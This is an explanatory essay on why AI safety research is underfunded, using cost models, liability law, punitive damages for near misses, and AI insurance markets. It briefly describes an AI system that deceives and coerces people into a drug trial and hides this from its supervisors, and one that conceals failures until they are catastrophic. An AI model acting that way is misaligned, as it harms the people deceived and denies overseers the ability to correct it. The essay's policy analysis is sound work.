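# Underinvestment in AI Safety Research: How Markets, Funders and Workers Respond to Delayed Catastrophic Risk

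## What it means to say that safety research is underfunded

AI safety research is work to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause serious harm. Some researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend (alignment). Others study how the systems work inside (interpretability), test them for dangerous abilities and tendencies (evaluation), or look for ways to supervise and stop them while they run (oversight). Developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, do some of this work. Universities, charities and government institutes do or pay for much of the rest.

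Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, a permanent loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. Many people who worry about this risk think the world spends too little on preventing it. Economists would call this underinvestment, which means spending below the social optimum. The social optimum is the level of spending at which one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, counting everyone affected. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

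### Safety research and capability research

Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more. The AI developer Anthropic, describing its own research in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), includes work that makes language models more efficient in this category. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a model's behaviour to particular internal components, is a clear case of safety research. Anthropic groups it with work that checks whether AI systems are really aligned.

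Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it to give more of the kind they prefer. This makes the model less prone to harmful replies and also easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledges that people in the field dispute whether this was "really" safety research, but argues that it was, because later safety techniques could not have existed without it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that answer, though its point about later techniques is fair.

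Researchers distinguish safety research from other AI research in two ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines technical safety research by its purpose, which is to make AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It divides this research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after they are built, and preparing society for failures and misuse. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test, which counts work as safety research only if its results are measurably separate from general gains in capability.

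They base this on an experiment with 26 chat models. They combined each model's scores on a dozen general tests into one capability score, then checked how closely results on safety tests followed it. MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers had used to measure alignment, had a correlation of about 79% with the capability score. The capability tests correlated with one another at only about 68% on average. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher "alignment" score as safety progress. Because the experiment evaluated tests, it provides little direct evidence about whether a given research project was worth doing.

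Estimates of total safety spending depend on the definition used. A definition based on purpose might include a developer's whole budget for human-feedback training, while the stricter test would include only the part that improves safety beyond what ordinary progress would have achieved. Purpose is easier to use when counting money because budgets and job titles are organized around it, but the resulting totals will probably be too high.

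### Delayed risk

A risk is delayed when the harm comes later than the decision that causes it. One example is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Casper and Mindermann point out that the risks spread irreversibly once the weights are out, and that users can remove the safeguards relatively easily. A developer that publishes weights this year cannot recall them if someone uses the model in an attack three years from now.

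Delay alone does not lead to too little prevention. A homeowner who puts off mending the roof will also pay for the water damage, and so has good reason to weigh the two costs. With AI, the harm may fall on people other than the one deciding, which makes it an externality. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a standard market failure, because private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many AI harms fall on third parties. A developer's incentive could be weak because it would bear little of the loss itself or because it heavily discounts losses that are years away, and either could be true without the other.

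Delay also makes evidence scarce. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt useless or harmful policies if they act early and may leave society exposed if they wait for proof. Funders of safety research face much the same problem, because the research has to be finished before the harm occurs, when the case for funding it is hardest to prove.

### Three claims under one word

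People who call safety research underfunded may be making any of these claims:

- Spending is below the social optimum. This is underinvestment in the economist's sense.
- Spending is small beside capability spending. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a newspaper column, compares developers' investment in safety roles to "a rounding error" next to the money that goes into more powerful systems.
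- An extra dollar would do unusually much good, compared with what it could do elsewhere. This is the claim that matters most to a donor choosing between causes.

Writers easily confuse these claims with one another, most often by inferring from the lopsided ratio that society should spend more. A small model helps to distinguish them.

### A model of the social optimum

Let s be everything that society spends on safety research before the danger arrives. Let L be the loss if the catastrophe happens, in dollars, and p0 the probability that it happens if nobody spends anything. Spending lowers the probability to

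p(s) = p0 · exp(−s/k)

The constant k measures how expensive safety is. Each k dollars spent removes about 63% of the remaining risk, and halving the risk costs about 0.69k. Each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a slightly more general curve, in which part of the risk remains no matter how much is spent.

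Society bears two costs, the spending itself and the expected loss that remains:

C(s) = s + p0 · L · exp(−s/k)

The total is lowest where its slope is zero, that is, where

1 = (p0 · L / k) · exp(−s/k)

The left side is one dollar of spending and the right side is the expected loss that this dollar prevents. Solving for s gives the social optimum:

s* = k · ln(p0 · L / k)

Putting s* back into the first equation gives a remaining risk of k/L. If p0·L is at most k, even the first dollar prevents at most a dollar of loss, so the best level of spending is zero.

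If p0 = 1%, L = $10 trillion and k = $1 billion, the expected loss with no spending is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. Dividing that by k gives 100, whose natural logarithm is about 4.6, so s* is about $4.6 billion. At that level of spending, the remaining risk is $1 billion divided by $10 trillion, or 0.01%, and the expected loss falls to $1 billion.

These numbers are illustrative. A loss of $10 trillion corresponds to about a million deaths if each life is valued at $10 million, a figure US government agencies commonly use. The 1% matches Jones's baseline for extinction risk over the next decade or so. He also cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

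The optimum, s*, rises slowly with p0 and L because they enter through a logarithm. Making either ten times larger raises s* from $4.6 billion to $6.9 billion. If the loss were eight billion lives at the same value per life, s* would only roughly triple, to about $13.6 billion.

### What a lopsided ratio does not prove

The formula for s* does not include capability spending. In the worked example, safety spending of $4.6 billion would be exactly optimal even if developers spent $1 trillion on capability research, which would give safety less than half a cent for every capability dollar. If capability and safety spending were each $3 billion, society would be underinvesting in safety by $1.6 billion, even though the ratio would look generous.

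The ratio has some value as a clue because faster capability research may raise p0, and in the example each doubling of p0 adds about $0.7 billion to optimal spending. But the increase in risk justifies that spending, so someone has to estimate the increase.

A small safety budget also does not prove that an extra dollar would do an unusual amount of good. Donors often assume it does. They reason that the best projects get money first, so a field with little money should still have good ones waiting. That reasoning works for comparing two fields with the same k. In the example, the first dollar prevents $100 of expected loss, and a dollar added after $3 billion prevents about $5. But if k were $200 billion, the first dollar would prevent only 50 cents of expected loss, even though the field had no funding yet.

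Safety research can also be underfunded without being a good opportunity for donors. A commenter on the essay *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, so more than a thousandfold) objected that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $5,000. If each life is worth $10 million, such a charity produces $2,000 of benefit per dollar, twenty times what even the first safety dollar achieves in the example. Safety research would then be underfunded by the economist's standard at every budget below $4.6 billion, but a donor would always do more good by giving to the charity. The objection is serious for donors but weaker against public spending, since a government can pay for both.

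The converse does hold in this model. If an extra dollar prevents far more than a dollar of expected harm, spending must be below the optimum.

### How well money buys safety

Of the three inputs, k is the least known. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an essay he wrote some years before publishing it, Sempere (2026) explains that a randomised trial would need several copies of the world, some with the research and some without. He instead made a rough estimate by dividing the cost of the AI safety field up to then by his guess at how much existential risk it had removed. He assumed that 300 to 10,000 people had worked in the field for three to seven years, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year each, and had reduced existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points. This gave a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per 0.01 percentage point. SoGive, which commissioned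 the essay, added doubts about all four inputs to this estimate.

If a catastrophe would cause a loss of $10 trillion, reducing its risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth $1 billion. Each dollar spent would then prevent more than $500 of expected loss at the low end of Sempere's cost range, but only 80 cents at the high end. His range is for reducing existential risk, where the loss would be so much larger that spending would be worthwhile even at the high end. How much to spend would still depend heavily on k.

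The dependence is not a simple one, as the table shows for p0 = 1% and L = $10 trillion.

| k | Social optimum s* | Remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | $0.7 billion | 0.001% |
| $1 billion | $4.6 billion | 0.01% |
| $10 billion | $23 billion | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | $35 billion | 0.5% |
| $100 billion or more | zero | 1% |

When reducing risk is cheap, a small budget removes nearly all of it. As it gets more expensive, the optimal budget rises, because the risk is still worth removing and each reduction costs more. Past a certain cost, the optimal budget falls, eventually to zero. Two people who agree completely about the danger could therefore recommend very different budgets, and the one who expects risk reduction to cost more might want either the larger or the smaller budget.

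Jones assumes a far larger k, though neither his value nor the one in the worked example is based on a measurement. His baseline is that spending a full year of GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, and he lets that share vary from zero to 99%. For a US economy of about $29 trillion, one half implies a k of roughly $42 trillion, some 42,000 times the figure in the worked example. He can justify heavy spending even with so large a k because the loss he counts is the lives of the whole population, which at $10 million each comes to more than $3,000 trillion.

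The shape of the curve is also a guess. If money could remove only half of the 1% risk, the optimum in the worked example would fall only to $3.9 billion, but the remaining risk would be 0.51% instead of 0.01%. If research yields little until there is a critical mass of it, a large programme could be worth funding even though one extra dollar would achieve nothing. Some spending may also increase the risk. Sempere raises the possibility that the AI safety community has done net harm by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become, and notes that people from circles close to it helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

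## Harm that falls on others and damages that cannot be collected

The model above has a single decision-maker who counts every loss. In practice, developers decide how much safety work to do on their own systems, and most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou gave the classic account of this problem in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One of his examples was railway engines whose sparks damaged the woods beside the line. A railway that owed the landowners nothing had no financial reason to consider the burnt trees, so it would tend to run too many trains and spend too little on preventing fires. Pigou's remedy was a tax that made the railway pay for the damage.

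Ronald Coase objected in 1960 that the landowners could pay the railway to prevent sparks if doing so cost less than the trees were worth. Such a bargain can work for a few landowners who know which railway threatens them. But an AI developer's potential victims include almost everyone alive and people not yet born, and each of them would be better off letting someone else pay.

### The developer's share of the loss

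Let b be the share of the loss L that the developer would bear itself. The developer then minimises

s + b · p0 · L · exp(−s/k)

and spends k · ln(b · p0 · L / k), or nothing if b · p0 · L is at most k. The table uses the earlier worked example, with p0 = 1%, L = $10 trillion and k = $1 billion.

| Developer's share b | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Expected loss to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
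| 100% | $4.6 billion | 0.01% | $1 billion |
| 20% | $3.0 billion | 0.05% | $5 billion |
| 5% | $1.6 billion | 0.2% | $20 billion |
| 2% | $0.7 billion | 0.5% | $50 billion |
| 1% or less | zero | 1% | $100 billion |

A developer that bears 5% of the loss spends about a third of the optimal amount on safety. The $3 billion it leaves unspent would have prevented $19 billion of expected loss. If the developer bears only 1% of the loss, the first dollar of safety spending prevents $100 of expected loss for society but only $1 for the developer, so it has no reason to start spending.

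### What liability law is supposed to do

If courts made developers pay for all the harm their systems did, b would be 100% and self-interest would lead to the social optimum. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) builds its case on this idea. Tort law lets people sue for injuries other than broken contracts. Weil used to campaign for a carbon tax, but he thinks lawsuits would work better for AI because two AI systems of the same size may carry very different risks, while a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Victims can also trace harm to a particular AI system more often than to a particular emitter.

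Courts mostly use one of two rules. Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm its activity caused however careful it was. Weil argues for strict liability for advanced AI in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* because negligence would require plaintiffs to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and courts do not count "you should not have built it" as one. Plaintiffs could find it very hard to identify such a precaution when nobody yet knows how to make the technology reliably safe.

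### When the damages exceed what the developer has

Strict liability does not help if the developer cannot pay. Economists call such a party judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, because they lose everything either way. Shavell also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses and then spend too little on running it safely.

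Limited liability extends the problem to the owners. Shareholders can lose their shares, but normally not their houses or other investments, so b can be no larger than the company's value divided by the loss. For a company worth $1 trillion and a loss of $10 trillion, b is at most 10%. The company would spend $2.3 billion on safety and leave a risk of 0.1%. If the possible loss were $100 trillion, optimal spending would rise to $6.9 billion, but the company would still spend $2.3 billion. Weil made the same point in the magazine Noema, arguing that once the harm is enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger it gets.

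Shavell proved that under strict liability, an injurer whose assets are below a certain level takes no care. In the worked example, that level is $100 billion, so any company worth that much or less would take no care.

He also found that negligence can work better than strict liability here, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. If courts required the optimal $4.6 billion of safety spending, a company worth more than about $3.7 trillion would find it cheaper to comply than to spend less and risk being sued. Under strict liability, the same company would spend only $3.6 billion. But this advantage depends on courts knowing what proper care is, and Weil prefers strict liability because he thinks they do not.

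How much this matters for real developers is disputed. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether a sudden liability of $20 billion would bankrupt them. He thought it extremely unlikely for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, whose market values were in the low trillions, and quite plausible for many startups. His figures date from mid-2025, and the startups' finances have changed a great deal since then. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, concluded to his own surprise that inability to pay was probably not the industry's main distortion. But he chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. The loss in the worked example is 500 times larger, so a company that could pay $20 billion could still be judgment-proof in a catastrophe of that size.

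The Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers specialising in AI already put the largest companies' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers have a product to sell, and their estimate covers current kinds of lawsuit, such as those over copyright and chatbot harm.

The bankruptcy of the chatbot company Character.AI is a small example of what victims face when a company runs out of money. When it filed in October 2026, it faced lawsuits accusing its chatbots of encouraging children to harm themselves, and anyone with an unsettled claim now has to collect from a bankrupt company. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* put its assets and its liabilities each between $50 million and $100 million. The lawsuits were only part of its trouble, since it was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month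 on running costs. CBS News's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported that its chief executive blamed a combination of legal, regulatory and operational problems.

### Harm without a defendant, or without a court

Victims also have to prove who harmed them. Weil describes a hypothetical case in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, OpenAI hurries in response, and a system that OpenAI released too early causes harm. Meta contributed to that harm, but Weil thinks no court would plausibly hold it liable. Trout similarly argues that when harm arises from many AI systems interacting, it may be impossible to say which one was responsible.

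Difficulty proving a case lowers b, just as a company's inability to pay full damages does. If victims of the $1 trillion company could prove their case only half the time, its expected liability would halve and b would fall from 10% to 5%.

No one could collect damages after human extinction, or after a permanent loss of control over AI in which courts no longer function. Any rule that applies only after the harm occurs therefore imposes no liability for the largest losses.

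### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes collecting damages before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond what the victims lost. These would equal the expected loss from the catastrophe that did not happen.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages.

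*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also by Weil, gives the general formula for one plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected loss from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct could have been expected to cause. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's risk of injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury would also halve the catastrophic risk. EA is the average of that figure over all the compensable harms. In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion, CP/CT is 1% and the last term is 1, which gives the $20 million.

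The last term is meant to stop developers from gaming the rule by suppressing small, visible failures while leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged.

The award also has to reflect how likely the near miss was, or the charge will be too small. Suppose the clinical-trial failure had only a one-in-ten chance of happening. A developer that expected to pay $2 billion in that event would count it as an expected cost of $200 million, a tenth of the expected loss it imposes on others, so the award would need to be $20 billion. The formula allows for this, because CT is the harm expected beforehand, but Weil suggests estimating CT from the harm the system actually did, which would make the award too small. Larger awards also bring back the judgment-proof problem. A developer that spent nothing on safety in the worked example would impose an expected loss of $100 billion, so with a one-in-ten chance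 of a near miss the right award would be $1 trillion.

In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil conceded that a system with a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe would lead to a damages award too big to pay. His scheme works best for risks that are small but still much too high.

Critics have raised several other objections:

- Near misses may be rare. If developers expect no warning before a catastrophe, they expect no punitive damages either. Weil accepts this as a real limit and says other policies would have to cover such risks. He adds that the scheme needs only the expectation of near misses, and that ideally developers would be careful enough never to pay.
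- Juries cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil replies that regulators and funders have to make the same estimate, and they make it before anything has gone wrong, when they know less. Jury errors would do little harm to incentives as long as they did not lean consistently one way. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a fixed formula to limit juries' discretion, which Weil thinks would track the risk less well.
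- US law stands in the way. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are wary of awards many times larger than the compensation. No precedent bases them on harm that never occurred. Weil does not expect courts to change this themselves and looks to legislatures.
- Strict liability could discourage useful innovation. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung raised this worry, and they see tort law as a gap-filler until regulation arrives. Developers do not capture all the benefits of AI, so making them pay for all the harm could tip the balance too far. Weil would subsidise the benefits directly instead of letting developers off the damage.

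I find the near-miss objection hardest to answer, because the scheme works least well for a system capable enough to hide its failures until they are catastrophic.

### Liability law in late 2026

Lawmakers and courts have recently made some AI claims easier to win. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software and AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove a defect and a causal link but not carelessness, and the directive removes the old financial caps on liability, according to the law firm Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Only individuals can claim, and some national governments are not ready. Matheson noted in *The New EU Product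 Liability Directive* (2026) that Ireland had published no draft law by 4 December.

Since 30 September, people harmed by an AI system in Italy have had a rebuttable presumption of causation in their favour and can sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. In China, by contrast, the Hangzhou Internet Court in January treated generative AI as a service, so a provider is liable for an error only if it was at fault, as Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* reports.

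In the United States, plaintiffs are applying ordinary product liability law to AI. Mondaq's *AI Product Liability* reports that the court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old's suicide, let a strict-liability claim go forward because a mass-marketed chatbot app is a product. In California, defendants can no longer argue that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* notes that they can still contest causation and foreseeability, and that the state has not adopted strict liability for AI.

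Broader measures are still proposals. In the autumn, several US senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, Law360 reported in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The EU withdrew a separate directive on AI liability, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for one. Members of the European Parliament were split over the idea in October, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The UK's Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on strict liability for software.

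Making claims easier to prove raises b for harms that a developer can afford to pay for. It raises b much less for a $10 trillion loss, because a company can't lose more than it is worth and no measure now in force adopts Weil's proposal to charge developers for near misses.

### Developers have something to lose too

One objection is that executives and staff already have enough reason to be careful, because extinction would kill them too and make their companies worthless.

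Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and its employees and their families number 20,000. At $10 million per life, those lives add $200 billion, for a total stake of $1.2 trillion. Extinction would kill eight billion people, a loss of $80,000 trillion at the same value per life, so the developer's share of the loss, b, is about 0.0015%. With p0 and k as before, the developer would spend about $2.5 billion, compared with a social optimum of $13.6 billion. Counting the 20,000 lives raises its spending by only about $0.2 billion. In a catastrophe that killed a million people at random, two or three of the 20,000 would die, which would add very little to the developer's stake.

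Weil imagines a developer with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The expected profit is $50 billion and the expected loss of life is valued at $80 billion, so the world should refuse the bet unless the product also benefits other people substantially. The developer would accept it because its own expected loss is only about $1.2 million.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil, objected that many people put the danger from AI development above 10%. At that level, self-interest gives a developer a strong reason to reduce the risk. If safety is as cheap as in the worked example, a developer that believed in a 10% risk would spend $4.8 billion and cut it to about 0.08%. That is still far too high for society, but it removes more than 99% of the danger. If k were $50 billion, the developer would stop reducing the risk at about 4%. The $10 million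 figure also comes from choices about small risks, and most people would want far more than $1 million to accept a 10% chance of death.

If developers knowingly run a risk of several percent, the externality alone can explain their choice only if safety is expensive. They may also doubt the danger, or believe that a rival would go ahead anyway. For developers who doubt the danger, Weil proposes mandatory liability insurance, which would bring in an insurer with its own money at stake.

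Trout objects to the judgment-proof model for a different reason. The model assumes that companies care only about their current assets, so it ignores future profits and motives other than money. Using market value instead of current assets answers much of the objection about profits, since share prices include the profits investors expect. The objection about motives is stronger. If the people in charge gave a stranger's life just a thousandth of the weight society does, the developer in the extinction example would spend $6.7 billion, far more than fear for its own people and its share price would justify. That is still only about half of the social optimum, and executives who spend this much have to answer to shareholders who may not share their concern.

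## Why insurers cover so little of the risk

A liability insurer agrees to pay the damages a policyholder owes, up to a limit, in return for a yearly premium. The premium has to cover the expected payout plus the insurer's costs and profit. Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of liability insurance and has a 2% chance each year of causing at least that much harm, so the expected payout is $20 million a year. If safety work halves that chance, the premium should fall by about $10 million at the next renewal, even if the accident would have been a decade away.

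Insurance can also make policyholders less careful, because someone else will pay for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, inspecting the business, and refusing to cover companies that do not take certain precautions. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let an insurer monitor their driving in the hope of a discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer still.

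Some insurers pay for research as well. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, note that insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to study the fire hazards of electricity. Insurers also set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, which developed crash ratings for cars and lobbied for airbags. Kvist co-founded Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), so they have a commercial interest in the comparison with AI.

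But an insurer can also save money by making its customers harder to sue. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging findings about security failures out of court, which can leave the failures unfixed. They also argued that insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that encourages developers to reduce the danger. Trout responds to that article on LawAI's website.

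### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers prefer risks where losses are independent of one another, past claims show how often to expect them, and the worst year would not exhaust the insurer's capital. Catastrophic AI risk meets none of these conditions.

The most important condition for insuring a risk is that claims are independent. Suppose an insurer sells $1 million policies to 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. If the claims are independent, it will pay about $100 million a year and almost never more than $140 million. But suppose all the businesses use the same AI model, and a fault in it produces all 10,000 claims at once in one year out of a hundred. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer needs $10 billion on hand to pay the claims.

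AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that, according to Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but cannot price a failure in a widely used AI model that leads to thousands of claims at the same time. If 3,000 companies each lost $400 million, the total would be $1.2 trillion. Trout puts the spare capital of all US property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, which they also hold against storms, fires and car crashes.

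Losses can also accumulate without a shared model. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified five ways AI could cause losses across several kinds of insurance at once. The law firm DAC Beachcroft warns that systems such as Anthropic's Mythos make attackers more likely to find a single software flaw and exploit it against many policyholders almost simultaneously.

A lack of past claims doesn't necessarily prevent insurers from estimating a risk well. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the government estimated once in 20,000 years. Trout reports that a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate, although they'd had very few accidents to learn from.

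Insurers do much worse with dangers they have not thought of. Before the 11 September 2001 attacks, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Researchers have at least named the main catastrophic dangers from AI, so insurers could start to model them.

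Modelling the risk would not give insurers the capital they lack. The $10 trillion loss in the earlier worked example is far more than the $20 billion insurers could cover for one company, and no insurer could pay out after human extinction. Trout hopes the precautions insurers require against smaller disasters will also make extinction less likely.

### The market in 2026

By November 2025, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, according to Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*. WR Berkley proposed excluding claims from any use of AI, including products that incorporate it. AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusions yet.

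Verisk, which writes the standard policy wording for much of the US industry, has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI since January. The broadest exclusion removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, which includes defamation, according to National Law Review. By the middle of 2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion lets an insurer use it, but few insurers have used one yet.

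Most existing cover is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes AI. The Hindustan Times reports that Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category. In October Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that it would advise clients to switch to other insurers if they imposed AI exclusions.

These disputes mostly concern businesses that use AI and harms such as a chatbot's false statements. They matter less for catastrophes because insurers had already excluded many of them. Trout thinks current policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure.

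Specialist cover for AI is growing from a very small base. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million. Covering the $10 trillion loss would take 200,000 such policies. AIUC and Testudo, two new specialist insurers, both have links to the Lloyd's of London market. They often test an AI system before insuring it, which gives the buyer a kind of safety audit. QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act, but only for companies that can show they comply with its governance rules. Other specialist policies have large gaps. Bloomberg Law describes some that exclude "black-box" systems, which the buyer cannot explain, and even developers cannot fully explain their most capable models.

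Developers want far more cover than they can buy. In October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, though Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) noted that the figure was disputed. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself. Testudo's chief executive told The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by the Hindustan Times, that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but nobody sells it.

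Anthropic similarly warned investors in the prospectus for its share sale that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence. But Anthropic also disclosed that its insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, CursDeGuvernare's *Prospectul de listare a Anthropic conține peste 90 de pagini* reports.

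### When insurance reduces harm

In a paper published in December 2025, Trout asks when buying insurance makes an industry safer despite moral hazard. He argues that companies must have some reason to take too little care without insurance, because otherwise the insurer has nothing to correct. The insurer must also have both the means and the motive to correct the problem.

He finds plenty to correct among AI developers, especially for catastrophes that harm people who are not their customers:

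- Developers are racing for market share, and work on rare disasters does little to help them win it.
- An accident at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, so each can free-ride on the others' caution.
- Startup founders tend to be overconfident, and the developer willing to move fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.
- Rivals can use one another's safety research without paying for it.

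Trout gives the judgment-proof problem less weight, partly because he doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if OpenAI or xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

Whether insurers would correct these problems depends on the kind of insurance. Insurers put more effort into a few large policies than into many small ones. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that it can increase frequent, minor pollution, while cover for rare disasters such as leaking storage tanks reduces harm. Mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, have the best record. A monopoly can also help, because no rival can take the insurer's customers after it has paid to make them safer.

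Trout concludes that insurance could do a lot of good but will not unless governments require it, and that a badly designed requirement would achieve little. For example, if many businesses had to carry about $100 million of cover for every sort of AI harm, insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could and do little to prevent the rest. The largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries.

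He proposes requiring only the few most advanced developers to buy cover, and only for named catastrophes. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer that it does not own. Insurers told him they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of that amount. He expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million. Governments would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurance companies form a joint pool if the developers did not.

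The earlier model suggests that the premium itself would provide only a modest incentive to spend on safety. A developer worth $1 trillion would spend $2.3 billion on safety without insurance. Adding $20 billion of cover, with a premium that accurately reflected the risk, would raise this by about $20 million. Even a developer that dismissed the danger entirely would save only 20 cents in premium with its first dollar of safety spending, because the insurer's expected payout is $200 million. The premium also wouldn't fall if the developer reduced the damage from a disaster from $10 trillion to $50 billion, since the insurer would pay $20 billion either way. Most of the benefit of insurance would have to come from the insurer's requirements, inspections and research.

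An insurer's technical competence is therefore crucial, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safer developer from a more dangerous one. Trout concedes that this would be hard, but says that regulators face the same difficulty and that a mutual insurer could borrow engineers from its members. Insurers could also require specific precautions even if they couldn't price them. Even crude premiums, based on how widely a company deploys its systems, would make rapid expansion more expensive.

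Trout worries that private oversight would displace public regulation before governments had built their own expertise. He is less worried that insurers would lobby against stricter liability, because a study of earlier US reforms found that insurers had surprisingly little influence.

### What happened with nuclear power

The closest precedent is American nuclear power. Utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not sell it. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to carry insurance, made them responsible for accidents whoever was at fault, and capped total liability at $560 million. Private insurers pooled their money to cover the first $60 million, and the government promised the rest. A 1975 amendment made all reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any plant, through payments collected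 afterwards. The cap is now about $16 billion.

The insurers' pool, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers worse run. Its ratings broadly agree with the federal regulator's. But it was already insuring operators when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979.

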